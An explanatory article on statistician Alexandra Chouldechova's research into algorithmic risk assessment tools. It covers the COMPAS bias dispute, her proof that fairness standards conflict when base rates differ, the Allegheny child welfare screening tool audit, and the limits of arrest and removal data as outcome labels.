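# Alexandra Chouldechova on risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare

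## Who Alexandra Chouldechova is and what the tools do

Alexandra Chouldechova is a statistician who studies risk assessment tools, which are statistical models or points systems that estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest. Courts in the United States consult these estimates when setting bail, and some child welfare agencies consult them when deciding which families to investigate. Chouldechova taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2014 to 2024 and now works at Microsoft Research in New York.

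Chouldechova supports public agencies using these predictions, but only under certain conditions. These concern the data behind a tool, the tests it has passed and the decisions that depend on it, and she has added more over the years. The main condition in her *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) is that developers should show that a tool will not disproportionately harm one group in the setting where a court plans to use it. *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), a policy brief she wrote with Kristian Lum, then at the University of Pennsylvania, lists more than a dozen questions for any jurisdiction considering a tool. They include whose records are in the data and whether a gain in accuracy is worth a loss in clarity.

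### From expert judgment to points

Slides for a talk by Chouldechova (2017), *Risk assessment and racial bias*, trace risk assessment to Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s developed a tool to predict which people released in Illinois would offend again. Early instruments relied on expert opinion, with professionals listing the factors they believed mattered and someone adding them up.

A statistical tool takes its factors and weights from records instead. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes and use a procedure such as regression to find the weight for each factor (such as age or number of previous arrests) that best predicts the outcome. They often round the weights to whole points. A new defendant's score is the sum of their points. Chouldechova and Lum note that this is already a form of machine learning, although the people who built the older tools would not have called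 it that.

A person can give a fact great weight in one case and ignore it in the next, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. But a formula uses only the factors its developers chose, and a person may know something that isn't in any database.

Before trial, risk assessment tools usually predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and judges use the scores to inform decisions about bail or release. Parole boards also use scores, and statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges consider them in sentencing, within the normal guidelines. At child abuse hotlines, scores help staff decide whether a call warrants an investigation. Some probation services use scores to decide who gets more help, so a high score does not always count against the person. Chouldechova's 2017 analysis covers only settings where a high score leads to a stricter penalty.

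### COMPAS and the charge of bias

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It became the best-known example in the field in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against black defendants in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They also described a Wisconsin case in which the scores influenced a sentence. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, but the judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

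A reader can follow the argument about Broward County with four quantities. The figures below come from ProPublica's data, and "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

| Quantity | Meaning | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | Among people not rearrested, the share labelled higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
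| False negative rate | Among people rearrested, the share labelled lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people labelled higher risk, the share rearrested | about 63% | about 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on two error rates. Of 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had been labeled higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 such white defendants (23%). Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have been labeled lower risk.

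Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the positive predictive value, which is nearly the same for both groups, so a judge can read a higher-risk label the same way whatever the defendant's race. The company's *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias and faults the journalists for using statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates.

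ProPublica conceded in reply that a group with more rearrests will have more people in the higher-risk category. It objected that COMPAS put 59% of black defendants in that category when only 51% were rearrested, but 35% of white defendants when 39% were. ProPublica also misdescribed its headline figure of 45% as a share of the black defendants labelled higher risk, when it is the share of black defendants with no new arrest who had been given that label. Among black defendants labelled higher risk, about 37% had no new arrest.

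Criminal history explains only part of the gap in false positives. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were 1.7 times as high.

Chouldechova's 2017 paper proves that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can have equal predictive value and equal false positive and false negative rates across them. Each side of the COMPAS dispute was therefore holding the tool to a standard that ruled out the other's, and she did not declare either side right. In *The bias detectives*, a feature in *Nature*, Courtland (2018) counts Chouldechova among the researchers who doubt that unequal error rates are in themselves a sign of bias. In her paper, she nonetheless treats them as a source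 of real harm wherever a high score means a harsher penalty.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The second case is the hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its staff either screen a call in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. They often decide without anyone having visited the family. Between April 2010 and May 2016 they screened out 52% of reports, and 53% of the children in those reports were reported again within two years. The county already held records on mental health, drug treatment, jail and homelessness services for many of the people named in a call, but reading them all could take hours.

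The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology, built it, and the county began using it in August 2016. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) describe the first version in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. It used a regression on 71 items of data to estimate the probability that the county would remove the child from home within two years if it investigated. The score is the rank of that probability, with each step covering a twentieth of the distribution. Two families who both score 19 can therefore differ more in estimated risk than a family that scores 6 and one that scores 10.

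The model does not use the caller's allegations, which the screener assesses instead. The developers give this as their main reason for ruling out full automation. Scores of 18 and above did trigger a "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor could overrule it.

The tool is used for only some calls. As Giammarise (2017) reported in *Auditor praises Allegheny County's use of algorithm in child welfare screening*, state law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges physical or sexual abuse, so the score is not used for those calls. It applies to reports of problems such as poor supervision, unsanitary housing, truancy or a parent's drug use, of which the county received more than 10,000 in 2016. The county introduced a second version in December 2018, and its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use.

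### Auditor, then co-author

In 2016 Erin Dalton, a deputy director in the county's human services department, asked Chouldechova to find out whether the AFST discriminated against particular groups. Chouldechova started working on the data in early 2017 and told Courtland that the model had some "pretty undesirable properties". Error rates differed between racial and ethnic groups by much more than expected.

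By 2018 Chouldechova was writing with the people who had built the AFST. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, both members of the original team, co-wrote the case study with her. It describes "our work on developing, validating, fairness auditing, and deploying" a model for the county, and an undated abstract for her talk *Statistical challenges in algorithmic fairness and accountability* uses similar words. She therefore writes about the AFST as someone who worked on it as well as a critic.

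The arrangement gave Chouldechova and colleagues access to the county's records, which they used to find and disclose two mistakes in the original accuracy tests. The developers had split the records at random, so one sibling from a call could be in the data that trained the model and another in the data that tested it. They had also picked the 71 items using all the data, including the test cases. Both mistakes made the model look better than it was. Chouldechova and colleagues add that finding them sooner would not have changed whether or how the county deployed the tool. That may well be right, but several of them had a stake in that conclusion.

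Her other ties are to organisations that support pretrial reform. Her Microsoft Research profile, *Alex Chouldechova*, lists a seat on a pretrial research board at Arnold Ventures and funding from the MacArthur Foundation, which also commissioned the 2020 brief. The Arnold foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool. The profile also lists her service on a Pittsburgh task force on public algorithms.

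Her public statements are recorded in varying detail. The 2020 brief is available in full and is her most detailed statement to officials. The 2017 talk is on the California courts' website as a set of slides, dated 4 December, with the argument in bullet points. The *Nature* feature quotes only a few of her words. There is also a half-hour podcast from her years at Carnegie Mellon. Its written summary, Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithms, Smart Cities, and How to Make Them Better for Everyone*, credits her with asking "who determines what is fair?" but doesn't give her answer.

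Two later talks turn to the families affected by the tools. In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, slides prepared for the National Institute of Statistical Sciences in September 2020, Chouldechova calls for systems that are "reliable and trusted". According to its abstract, a more recent Simons Foundation lecture, *Algorithms in the Child Welfare System*, was to include reflections on the role of research "in systems widely perceived as unjust", but the abstract does not show what Chouldechova concluded.

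### The case for keeping the tools

After many pages on how a tool can do harm, the 2017 paper ends by defending the use of such tools: "We should not abandon the data-driven approach on the basis of negative headlines." The defense's two premises are that statistical prediction tends to be more accurate than professional judgment and that human decisions may be racially biased as well.

The first claim, that the tools are more accurate than humans, has a long history. Chouldechova cites the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review and a meta-analysis from 2000, and the 2018 case study says that decades of research have largely upheld Meehl's conclusion. The 2020 brief is more cautious and attributes the claim to "proponents". A different co-author or a more sceptical readership might explain the change.

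A tool can predict better than a person and still often be wrong. Of the Broward County defendants whom COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were rearrested. Chouldechova and Lum doubt that more advanced models will do much better, because future arrests and missed court dates are hard to predict from any data.

Comparing tools with judges is hard because courts learn what released defendants do next, but never what jailed defendants would have done. Chouldechova and Lum cite simulations suggesting that courts could release more people with no rise in missed hearings or rearrests if judges followed the tools exactly, which real judges do not do. Porter, Redcross and Miratrix (2020) report in *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* that a larger share of defendants went free before trial after Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted pretrial risk assessments. They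 found no evidence of a change in court attendance or new charges. Because this result concerns a change of policy, it leaves open whether the tool forecasts better than the judges did.

Child welfare has newer and more direct evidence. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared child protection decisions made with and without access to an algorithm. Access appears to have reduced maltreatment, and it did not widen disparities between groups of children. This is probably the best support for Chouldechova's conclusion, but it supports the claim that workers do better with a score than without one, which is different from Meehl's claim. It is also unclear how access produces the benefit, because Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

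The evidence for human bias is mixed, and Chouldechova words the premise carefully. The 2017 paper cites research "investigating whether" human decisions show racial bias. The 2018 case study cites findings that hotline staff were more likely to screen in black children than white children, even when the black children were at lower risk. It also says that research on the child welfare system as a whole has reached no consensus. If staff do apply a lower threshold to black families, a county could use a numerical score to set one cut-off for everyone. This would help much less if the records used to calculate the score carry the same bias.

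Neither premise exempts a tool from scrutiny, and Chouldechova does not suggest otherwise in the 2017 paper. Right after the sentence about headlines, she writes that instruments must be "demonstrably free from the kinds of biases that could lead to disparate impact", her term for unintended and disproportionate harm to one group. That is a demanding standard, since she has just proved that a tool that passes one reasonable test of fairness will often have to fail another.

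## Why a tool cannot meet every standard of fairness at once

The proof takes a few lines of algebra and concerns three standards that are easy to confuse because they all compare how a score performs in two groups. In Chouldechova's notation, S is a person's score, R is their group (b for black, w for white), and Y is 1 if they reoffend and 0 if not. Anyone who scores above a chosen cutoff counts as high risk. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

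- Calibration: each score carries the same chance of reoffending in both groups. For every score s, P(Y=1 | S=s, R=b) = P(Y=1 | S=s, R=w).
- Predictive parity: the high-risk label carries the same chance of reoffending in both groups. P(Y=1 | S>cutoff, R=b) = P(Y=1 | S>cutoff, R=w). In other words, the positive predictive values (PPV) are equal.
- Error rate balance: the false positive rates (FPR) are equal and so are the false negative rates (FNR). P(S>cutoff | Y=0, R=b) = P(S>cutoff | Y=0, R=w), and P(S≤cutoff | Y=1, R=b) = P(S≤cutoff | Y=1, R=w).

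Calibration and predictive parity concern what people with a given score went on to do, whereas error rate balance concerns how the tool had labelled people with a given outcome.

A calibrated tool can still fail to meet predictive parity, because the label "high risk" covers several scores. If the high-risk members of one group mostly score 9 or 10 and those in the other mostly score 5 or 6, the label will be right more often in the group with the higher scores. Chouldechova also mentions statistical parity, which requires a tool to label the same share of each group high risk. She sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though it may suit hiring or admissions.

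### The proof and a small example

Take a group of N people and sort them by label and outcome.

| | Labelled low risk | Labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reoffend | True negatives (TN) | False positives (FP) |
| Reoffends | False negatives (FN) | True positives (TP) |

If the base rate is p, then pN people reoffend and (1−p)N do not. The tool catches all the reoffenders except the share it misses, so TP = pN × (1−FNR). The PPV is TP/(TP+FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

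FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Suppose that two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR. The second and third factors are then equal, so the false positive rates can differ only through the odds of reoffending, p/(1−p). With base rates of 50% and 40%, the odds are 1 and 0.67, so the false positive rate in the first group must be one and a half times that in the second. A developer can close this gap only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ. If a tool correctly flags at least some people who reoffend, all three measures can be equal across the groups only when the base rates are equal or the PPV is 100%, meaning that the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

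Chouldechova gave the California courts an example with ten people in each group.

| | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 4 | 5 |
| Flagged as high risk | 3 | 6 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 2 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 2/3 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 1/6 = 17% | 2/5 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 2/4 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |

The label means the same for both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, purple people are more than twice as likely as blue people to get it. Part of the gap arises because the tool catches a larger share of purple reoffenders. If it had missed half of them, as it did in the blue group, the formula would still give a purple false positive rate of 25%.

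Courtland's version of the example in *Nature* isolates the effect of the base rates. Three of ten blue people and six of ten purple people are rearrested. The tool has the same PPV (67%) and false negative rate (33%) for both groups, but its false positive rate is 14% for blue people and 50% for purple people.

Other researchers found much the same conflict at about the same time. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) work with the scores themselves rather than a cutoff. They prove that a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for reoffenders and also for non-reoffenders, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Sam Corbett-Davies and three co-authors reached the same conclusion as Chouldechova about predictive parity and error rates in the *Washington Post* in October 2016.

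### From a score to a longer sentence

Chouldechova applied the formula to 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 3,696 of them black and 2,454 white, using the data behind ProPublica's charge of bias. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. It also roughly met predictive parity when she counted scores above 4, or above any higher cutoff, as high risk. Since the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, the error rates had to differ.

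The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the gap in false positive rates results from the difference in base rates. If COMPAS's PPV and false negative rate for black defendants had equaled those for white defendants, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 38%, compared with actual rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

Some critics of ProPublica argued that a cutoff of 4 was too low and proposed 7. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at 7. A cutoff that high also misses many reoffenders, which is hard to justify if, as estimates suggest, a missed reoffender costs at least 2.6 times as much as a false alarm.

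Criminal history does not fully explain the gap either. After adjustment for it and other factors, the odds of a false high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants, down from 2.6 times. The gap also appeared among people charged only with misdemeanours, including those with few prior offences. For this reason, Chouldechova warned in the first version of the paper, from October 2016, that balancing overall error rates might not be enough, because a tool could have equal rates for the two races overall and still have unequal rates among people with similar records.

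To connect these rates to punishment, Chouldechova imagines a very simple sentencing rule. The guidelines set a minimum and a maximum, low-risk defendants get the minimum and high-risk defendants get the maximum. (The February 2017 preprint prints the two cases the wrong way round, but its proof uses them as described here.) Among people who will not reoffend, the average sentence is the minimum plus the false positive rate times the range. The difference between the groups is therefore:

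(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of black defendants − FPR of white defendants)

Suppose that sentences range from no jail to twelve months. At the Broward rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Among people who do reoffend, black defendants would serve about 2.4 months more on average, which is the twelve-month range times the gap in false negative rates.

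Chouldechova then applied sentence ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward defendants. Black defendants would have received longer sentences on average, whether or not they went on to reoffend, except in the most serious category of charge, which contained few people. She also tried a rule with no cutoff, in which the sentence rises with each step in the score from 1 to 10, and found the same pattern. No court sets sentences this mechanically, and she had to assume the same prior record score for everyone. The exercise shows how a gap in error rates could lead to a gap in punishment, but does not measure what judges in Florida or Pennsylvania do.

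### Which standard to give up

Developers cannot change the base rates, but they can choose which equality to sacrifice. Chouldechova sets out three options:

- Keep PPVs and false positive rates equal, and let false negative rates differ.
- Keep PPVs and false negative rates equal, and let false positive rates differ.
- Keep both error rates equal, and let PPVs differ.

To bring the false positive rate for black defendants in Broward County down to the rate for white defendants while keeping PPVs equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. Black defendants who would not reoffend would no longer face longer sentences than their white counterparts, but among people who did reoffend, white defendants would get longer sentences than black defendants.

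Chouldechova therefore writes that giving up equal PPVs may be preferable "at least in some cases". If the PPVs can differ by even five percentage points, a large range of error rates becomes possible. Making the error rates exactly equal requires a larger gap in PPVs. For black defendants to have had the same error rates as white defendants, the formula requires a PPV of about 70% for them, against 59% for white defendants. A judge would then need to know that "high risk" means something different depending on the defendant's race.

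Setting a higher cutoff for black defendants can help a tool meet some standards of fairness, but it raises legal problems. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, point out that a court could then release a black defendant and detain a white defendant who is equally risky. They expect such a rule to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A similar ethical objection is that two people who pose the same risk should not be treated differently because of their race.

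They also trained their own model on Broward County data to predict violent reoffending, and used it to compare rules that each detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a single cutoff, equalising false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single cutoff would have released. But the single cutoff detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

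Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that separate cutoffs for each group are the most accurate way to equalise false positive rates. They criticise a popular alternative, in which developers use race or sex to train a model but hide it when the model makes decisions. Such a model relies on traits that correlate with the hidden one. In their simulated hiring data, it rejected women with more than twelve years' experience because they had short hair. They also note that the legal status of separate treatment is debated, and that in some settings people may see it as "itself a form of discrimination". Their examples come from hiring, admissions and marketing rather than the courts, where the stakes and the law differ.

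The objection to separate treatment is weaker where the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court has accepted the practice. Separate tools hold men and women to the same standard of risk. Separate cutoffs by race in Broward County would hold black and white defendants to different standards, because a given COMPAS score already corresponds to roughly the same risk for both groups.

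### Are unequal error rates a sign of bias?

Sharad Goel, a computer scientist then at Stanford, told Courtland that the gap in error rates is "more or less a statistical artefact". The gap can appear even when a tool estimates everyone's risk correctly and a court applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose each person's risk is either 20% or 60%, and the court flags anyone at 50% or more. In one group of 100 people, 50 are at 60%. The court flags those 50, and 20 of them will not reoffend. The whole group has 60 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 33%. In another group of 100, only 20 are at 60%. The court wrongly flags 8 of the 72 non-reoffenders, or 11%.

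Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the court treats people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had shown that the rates can differ even when the base rates are equal, if one group has more people at very low and very high risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel would prefer that a court estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone, set by weighing the benefits of detention against its harms. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. In their view, the impossibility results mostly show that flawed definitions of fairness conflict, and they set no deep limit on fairness.

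Corbett-Davies and colleagues also criticize calibration. They imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The official uses black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated, but the court detains only black defendants, those scored at 40%.

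Chouldechova seems to accept much of this, given the doubts that Courtland reported. She and her colleagues call it "widely contested" whether unequal error rates show bias, and leave the question open. This is compatible with her concern about disparate impact. Whether a tool is biased depends on how the gap in error rates arose, but the sentencing formula includes only the size of the gap, so a person who would not have reoffended serves the extra months whatever the cause.

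The last slide of Chouldechova's talk to the courts reads "Fairness is a process property," meaning that an unbiased tool can still have a disparate impact, depending on how people use it. If a probation service responds to high scores with extra help, a false positive means an offer of support that someone did not need. In the sentencing formula, the gap in error rates is multiplied by the range of penalties, so a narrower range reduces the disparity. A court cannot remove the gap in error rates without giving something else up, but it can decide how much the label affects the penalty. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who take the opposite side of the argument, similarly suggest raising the cutoff for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

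The remaining disagreement is about justification. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that disparate impact rules in US law apply mainly to areas such as employment and housing, and forbid only disparities that lack an adequate justification. Chouldechova uses the term more broadly, with no exception for justified disparities. Goel's argument is a good reason not to conclude from unequal error rates that a tool is biased. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about criminal sentences, because it relies on the assumption that a higher predicted risk justifies a harsher penalty.

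### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorem rules out exact equality, which no agency needs. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites an earlier study of 18 real datasets that allowed small disparities. The researchers found many models that nearly met the conflicting standards at once, and concluded that the theory often overstates the practical trade-off. This fits Chouldechova's own finding that allowing a five-point difference in PPV leaves a lot of room to meet the other standards.

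*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that a score's violations of calibration and of equal average scores must add up to at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. For a gap of 12 percentage points, as in Broward County, and an average error of 0.4 (chosen here for illustration), the minimum is about 5 points. That is modest, but it applies to average scores, and the error rates at a particular cutoff can be much further apart.

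The conflict between fairness standards is more serious when base rates differ more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a cutoff of 0.5, the PPVs are close, at 73% and 69%, but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%, and no common cutoff makes those rates equal.

Two other papers from 2026 examine ways around the problem. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* offers a method for turning scores that are calibrated within each group into decisions with predictive parity. If the scores are slightly off, the PPVs differ by at most twice the largest calibration error. This is useful to an agency that has already chosen predictive parity, but it doesn't help an agency choose a standard. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption that base rates are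 fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a tool, base rates can change, and a designer can sometimes achieve error rate balance and predictive parity together. But where complying with the rules is generally harder for one group, this works only if the rewards or penalties also differ by group, which would be hard to defend in a criminal court.

Researchers can also hide the conflict without meaning to. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single measure of fairness can obscure the trade-off. It also cites work in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from an audit study.

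Agencies therefore have to decide which errors matter most in their own setting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, and equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to further review. A child abuse hotline is closer to the screening test, though an investigation itself burdens a family.

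### The audit of the Allegheny tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool had problems with both calibration and error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a copy of it. They built the copy by repeating the developers' selection of variables on the training data alone, to avoid the mistakes in the original accuracy tests. They then scored 14,417 records, one per child per call, from calls that staff had screened in.

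The copy was poorly calibrated at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20, the county removed 50% of black children and 30% of white children from home within two years. A white child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a black child who scored 18. If removal is an equally good measure of danger in both groups, the tool was overstating the risk to white children relative to black children. Courtland reported in June 2018 that the reasons were still unclear.

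Error rates also differed, and by more than Chouldechova had expected. With a cutoff of 16, which flags the riskiest quarter of cases, the false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children than for other groups. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this could make the county seem to over-investigate mixed-race families. They add that a call can be worth investigating even if the child stays at home, so a false positive in their data is not always a mistake by the county. Similar checks by sex and poverty found no strong sign of bias.

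The impossibility result explains only some of the imbalance in the tool's error rates. A calibrated tool will have some imbalance when removal rates differ between groups, but this tool was not calibrated where it mattered most. The miscalibration also weakens the argument that a score lets the county hold every family to the same cutoff, because a cutoff of 18 meant a lower chance of removal for white children than for black children.

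A newer model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), had smaller differences at the low end of the scale but was still miscalibrated at the top. Chouldechova and colleagues were considering correcting the scores separately within each racial group. This would require using a child's race to calculate the score, which an ethical review commissioned by the county had allowed if it substantively improved the predictions.

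## What the tools predict and what the data leave out

The fairness tests of COMPAS and the Allegheny tool all treat the recorded outcome as the truth. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only whether the police arrested the defendant again. Chouldechova's slides for the California courts include the question "Are we happy with an unbiased prediction of who gets caught?"

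### Rearrest and reoffending

Chouldechova illustrated the problem by changing one detail in her example of the blue and purple groups. In the new version, one blue person whom the tool had flagged, and whom the data listed as a non-reoffender, had committed another crime, but the police never caught them.

| | Blue, as recorded | Blue, counting the uncaught person | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
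| Positive predictive value | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 0% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Both groups now reoffend at the same rate, so different base rates can no longer explain the gap in false positives, which has grown from 23 to 40 percentage points. The tool also fails predictive parity, which it had seemed to meet. But if the person the police missed had been labelled low risk, the blue group's predictive value would have stayed at 67% and its false negative rate would have risen to 60%.

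Many offenders escape arrest. The 2017 paper cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Chouldechova warned that if offenders in one group are more likely to escape arrest, tests of a tool's fairness may give misleading results.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) work out how much this could matter for COMPAS. They call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists". To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the police make no false arrests and that all hidden recidivists are white. They admit that this is implausible, and show in a supplement how to drop the second assumption.

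If white defendants in Broward County really reoffended as often as black defendants, about 12% of white defendants would be hidden recidivists. Applying the paper's formulas to ProPublica's figures then gives a white false positive rate between 5% and 29%, depending on how many hidden recidivists COMPAS had flagged, compared with 45% for black defendants. The white false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for black defendants. The gaps in error rates would therefore remain under these assumptions, which weakens the reply that they merely reflect different rates of reoffending.

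Even if fewer people had reoffended without being arrested, at least one of the tool's error gaps would still be wider than it appears in the arrest data. Counting these people would narrow the gap in false positives only if COMPAS had flagged less than about 23% of them, and the gap in false negatives only if it had flagged more than about 52%, and both conditions cannot be true at once.

Whether the police miss more white offenders depends on the crime, but for drug crimes they probably do. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Some researchers therefore test tools only against arrests for violent crimes, where officers have less discretion.

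*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which Chouldechova co-wrote, examines that solution using data on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Crime | White offender | Black offender |
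|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Here the police missed more black offenders, the opposite of the usual worry. Geography explains much of the gap. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were black. Within each city the police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's cases with a black offender and 5% of those with a white one. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

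A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending by people in Memphis. It could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Correcting the records for assault and robbery might widen the difference in base rates between black and white defendants, whereas in the courts example it closed that difference. But this analysis covers only crimes that the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent crimes. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that their data cannot support a correction, and that a crude one could make disparities worse.

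### Removal from home as a stand-in for danger

Allegheny County wants to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records this directly. The first version of the AFST instead predicted whether the child would be removed from home. Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, removal is on record and is a good sign of severe maltreatment. Second, hotline staff do not decide whether a child is removed. If the tool had predicted something they controlled, they might have made its predictions come true by acting on its scores.

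The first version had a second score, which estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if staff closed the call. County leaders never liked it. People make repeat reports for many reasons that often don't warrant an investigation, and a county review found that the score was poor at identifying the calls that did warrant one. At the end of 2014, after the period covered by the training data, Pennsylvania had also widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, so the training data reflected an outdated pattern of calls.

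Tools that predict removal from the home can miss children who are at risk but could stay there safely if the family got help. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme, Chouldechova and colleagues (2021) warn that such a tool could direct staff towards the families they will end up separating. They found calls that hotline staff consistently treated as high risk but that a model trained on removals did not.

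Chouldechova and her coauthors address this problem by learning from staff decisions where the staff agree. They train a model to predict whether staff will investigate a call, pick out the calls where it is almost certain, and check that this certainty doesn't come from the habits of one or two workers. They use the staff's decision as the label for those calls and removal as the label for the rest. This made the model more precise on the cases that the removal label had missed. However, staff may agree because they share a prejudice. A mild tendency to investigate one group more often would not make the model almost certain, but a uniform practice would, and the data alone cannot show whether that practice is right.

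Allegheny County now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. An Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center website says the tool predicts placement in foster care. A screener who treats a prediction of foster care placement as a measure of harm may draw conclusions that the score can't support.

### Learning only from investigated families

The county can learn whether an investigation would lead to a child's removal only by investigating. Chouldechova and colleagues could use only 46,503 of 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, because staff had closed the other 40% without an investigation. The model therefore learned only from families that screeners had chosen to investigate, but the county uses it to decide which of all the referred families to investigate.

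As a partial check, the team looked at families whose calls staff had closed but who were soon reported again and then investigated. In early analyses the model performed well on these families, which is mildly reassuring, but a family that is reported again may differ from one that never is. Researchers studying bail can compare strict and lenient judges, who often get their cases more or less at random. That method doesn't carry over to hotline staff, because they sit together and confer.

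The two testing mistakes that the team disclosed also made measured accuracy too high. Most of the overestimate came from splitting siblings between the training and test data, because children in the same report often have the same outcome. The team also included the test cases when choosing items, which favoured items that happened to fit those cases.

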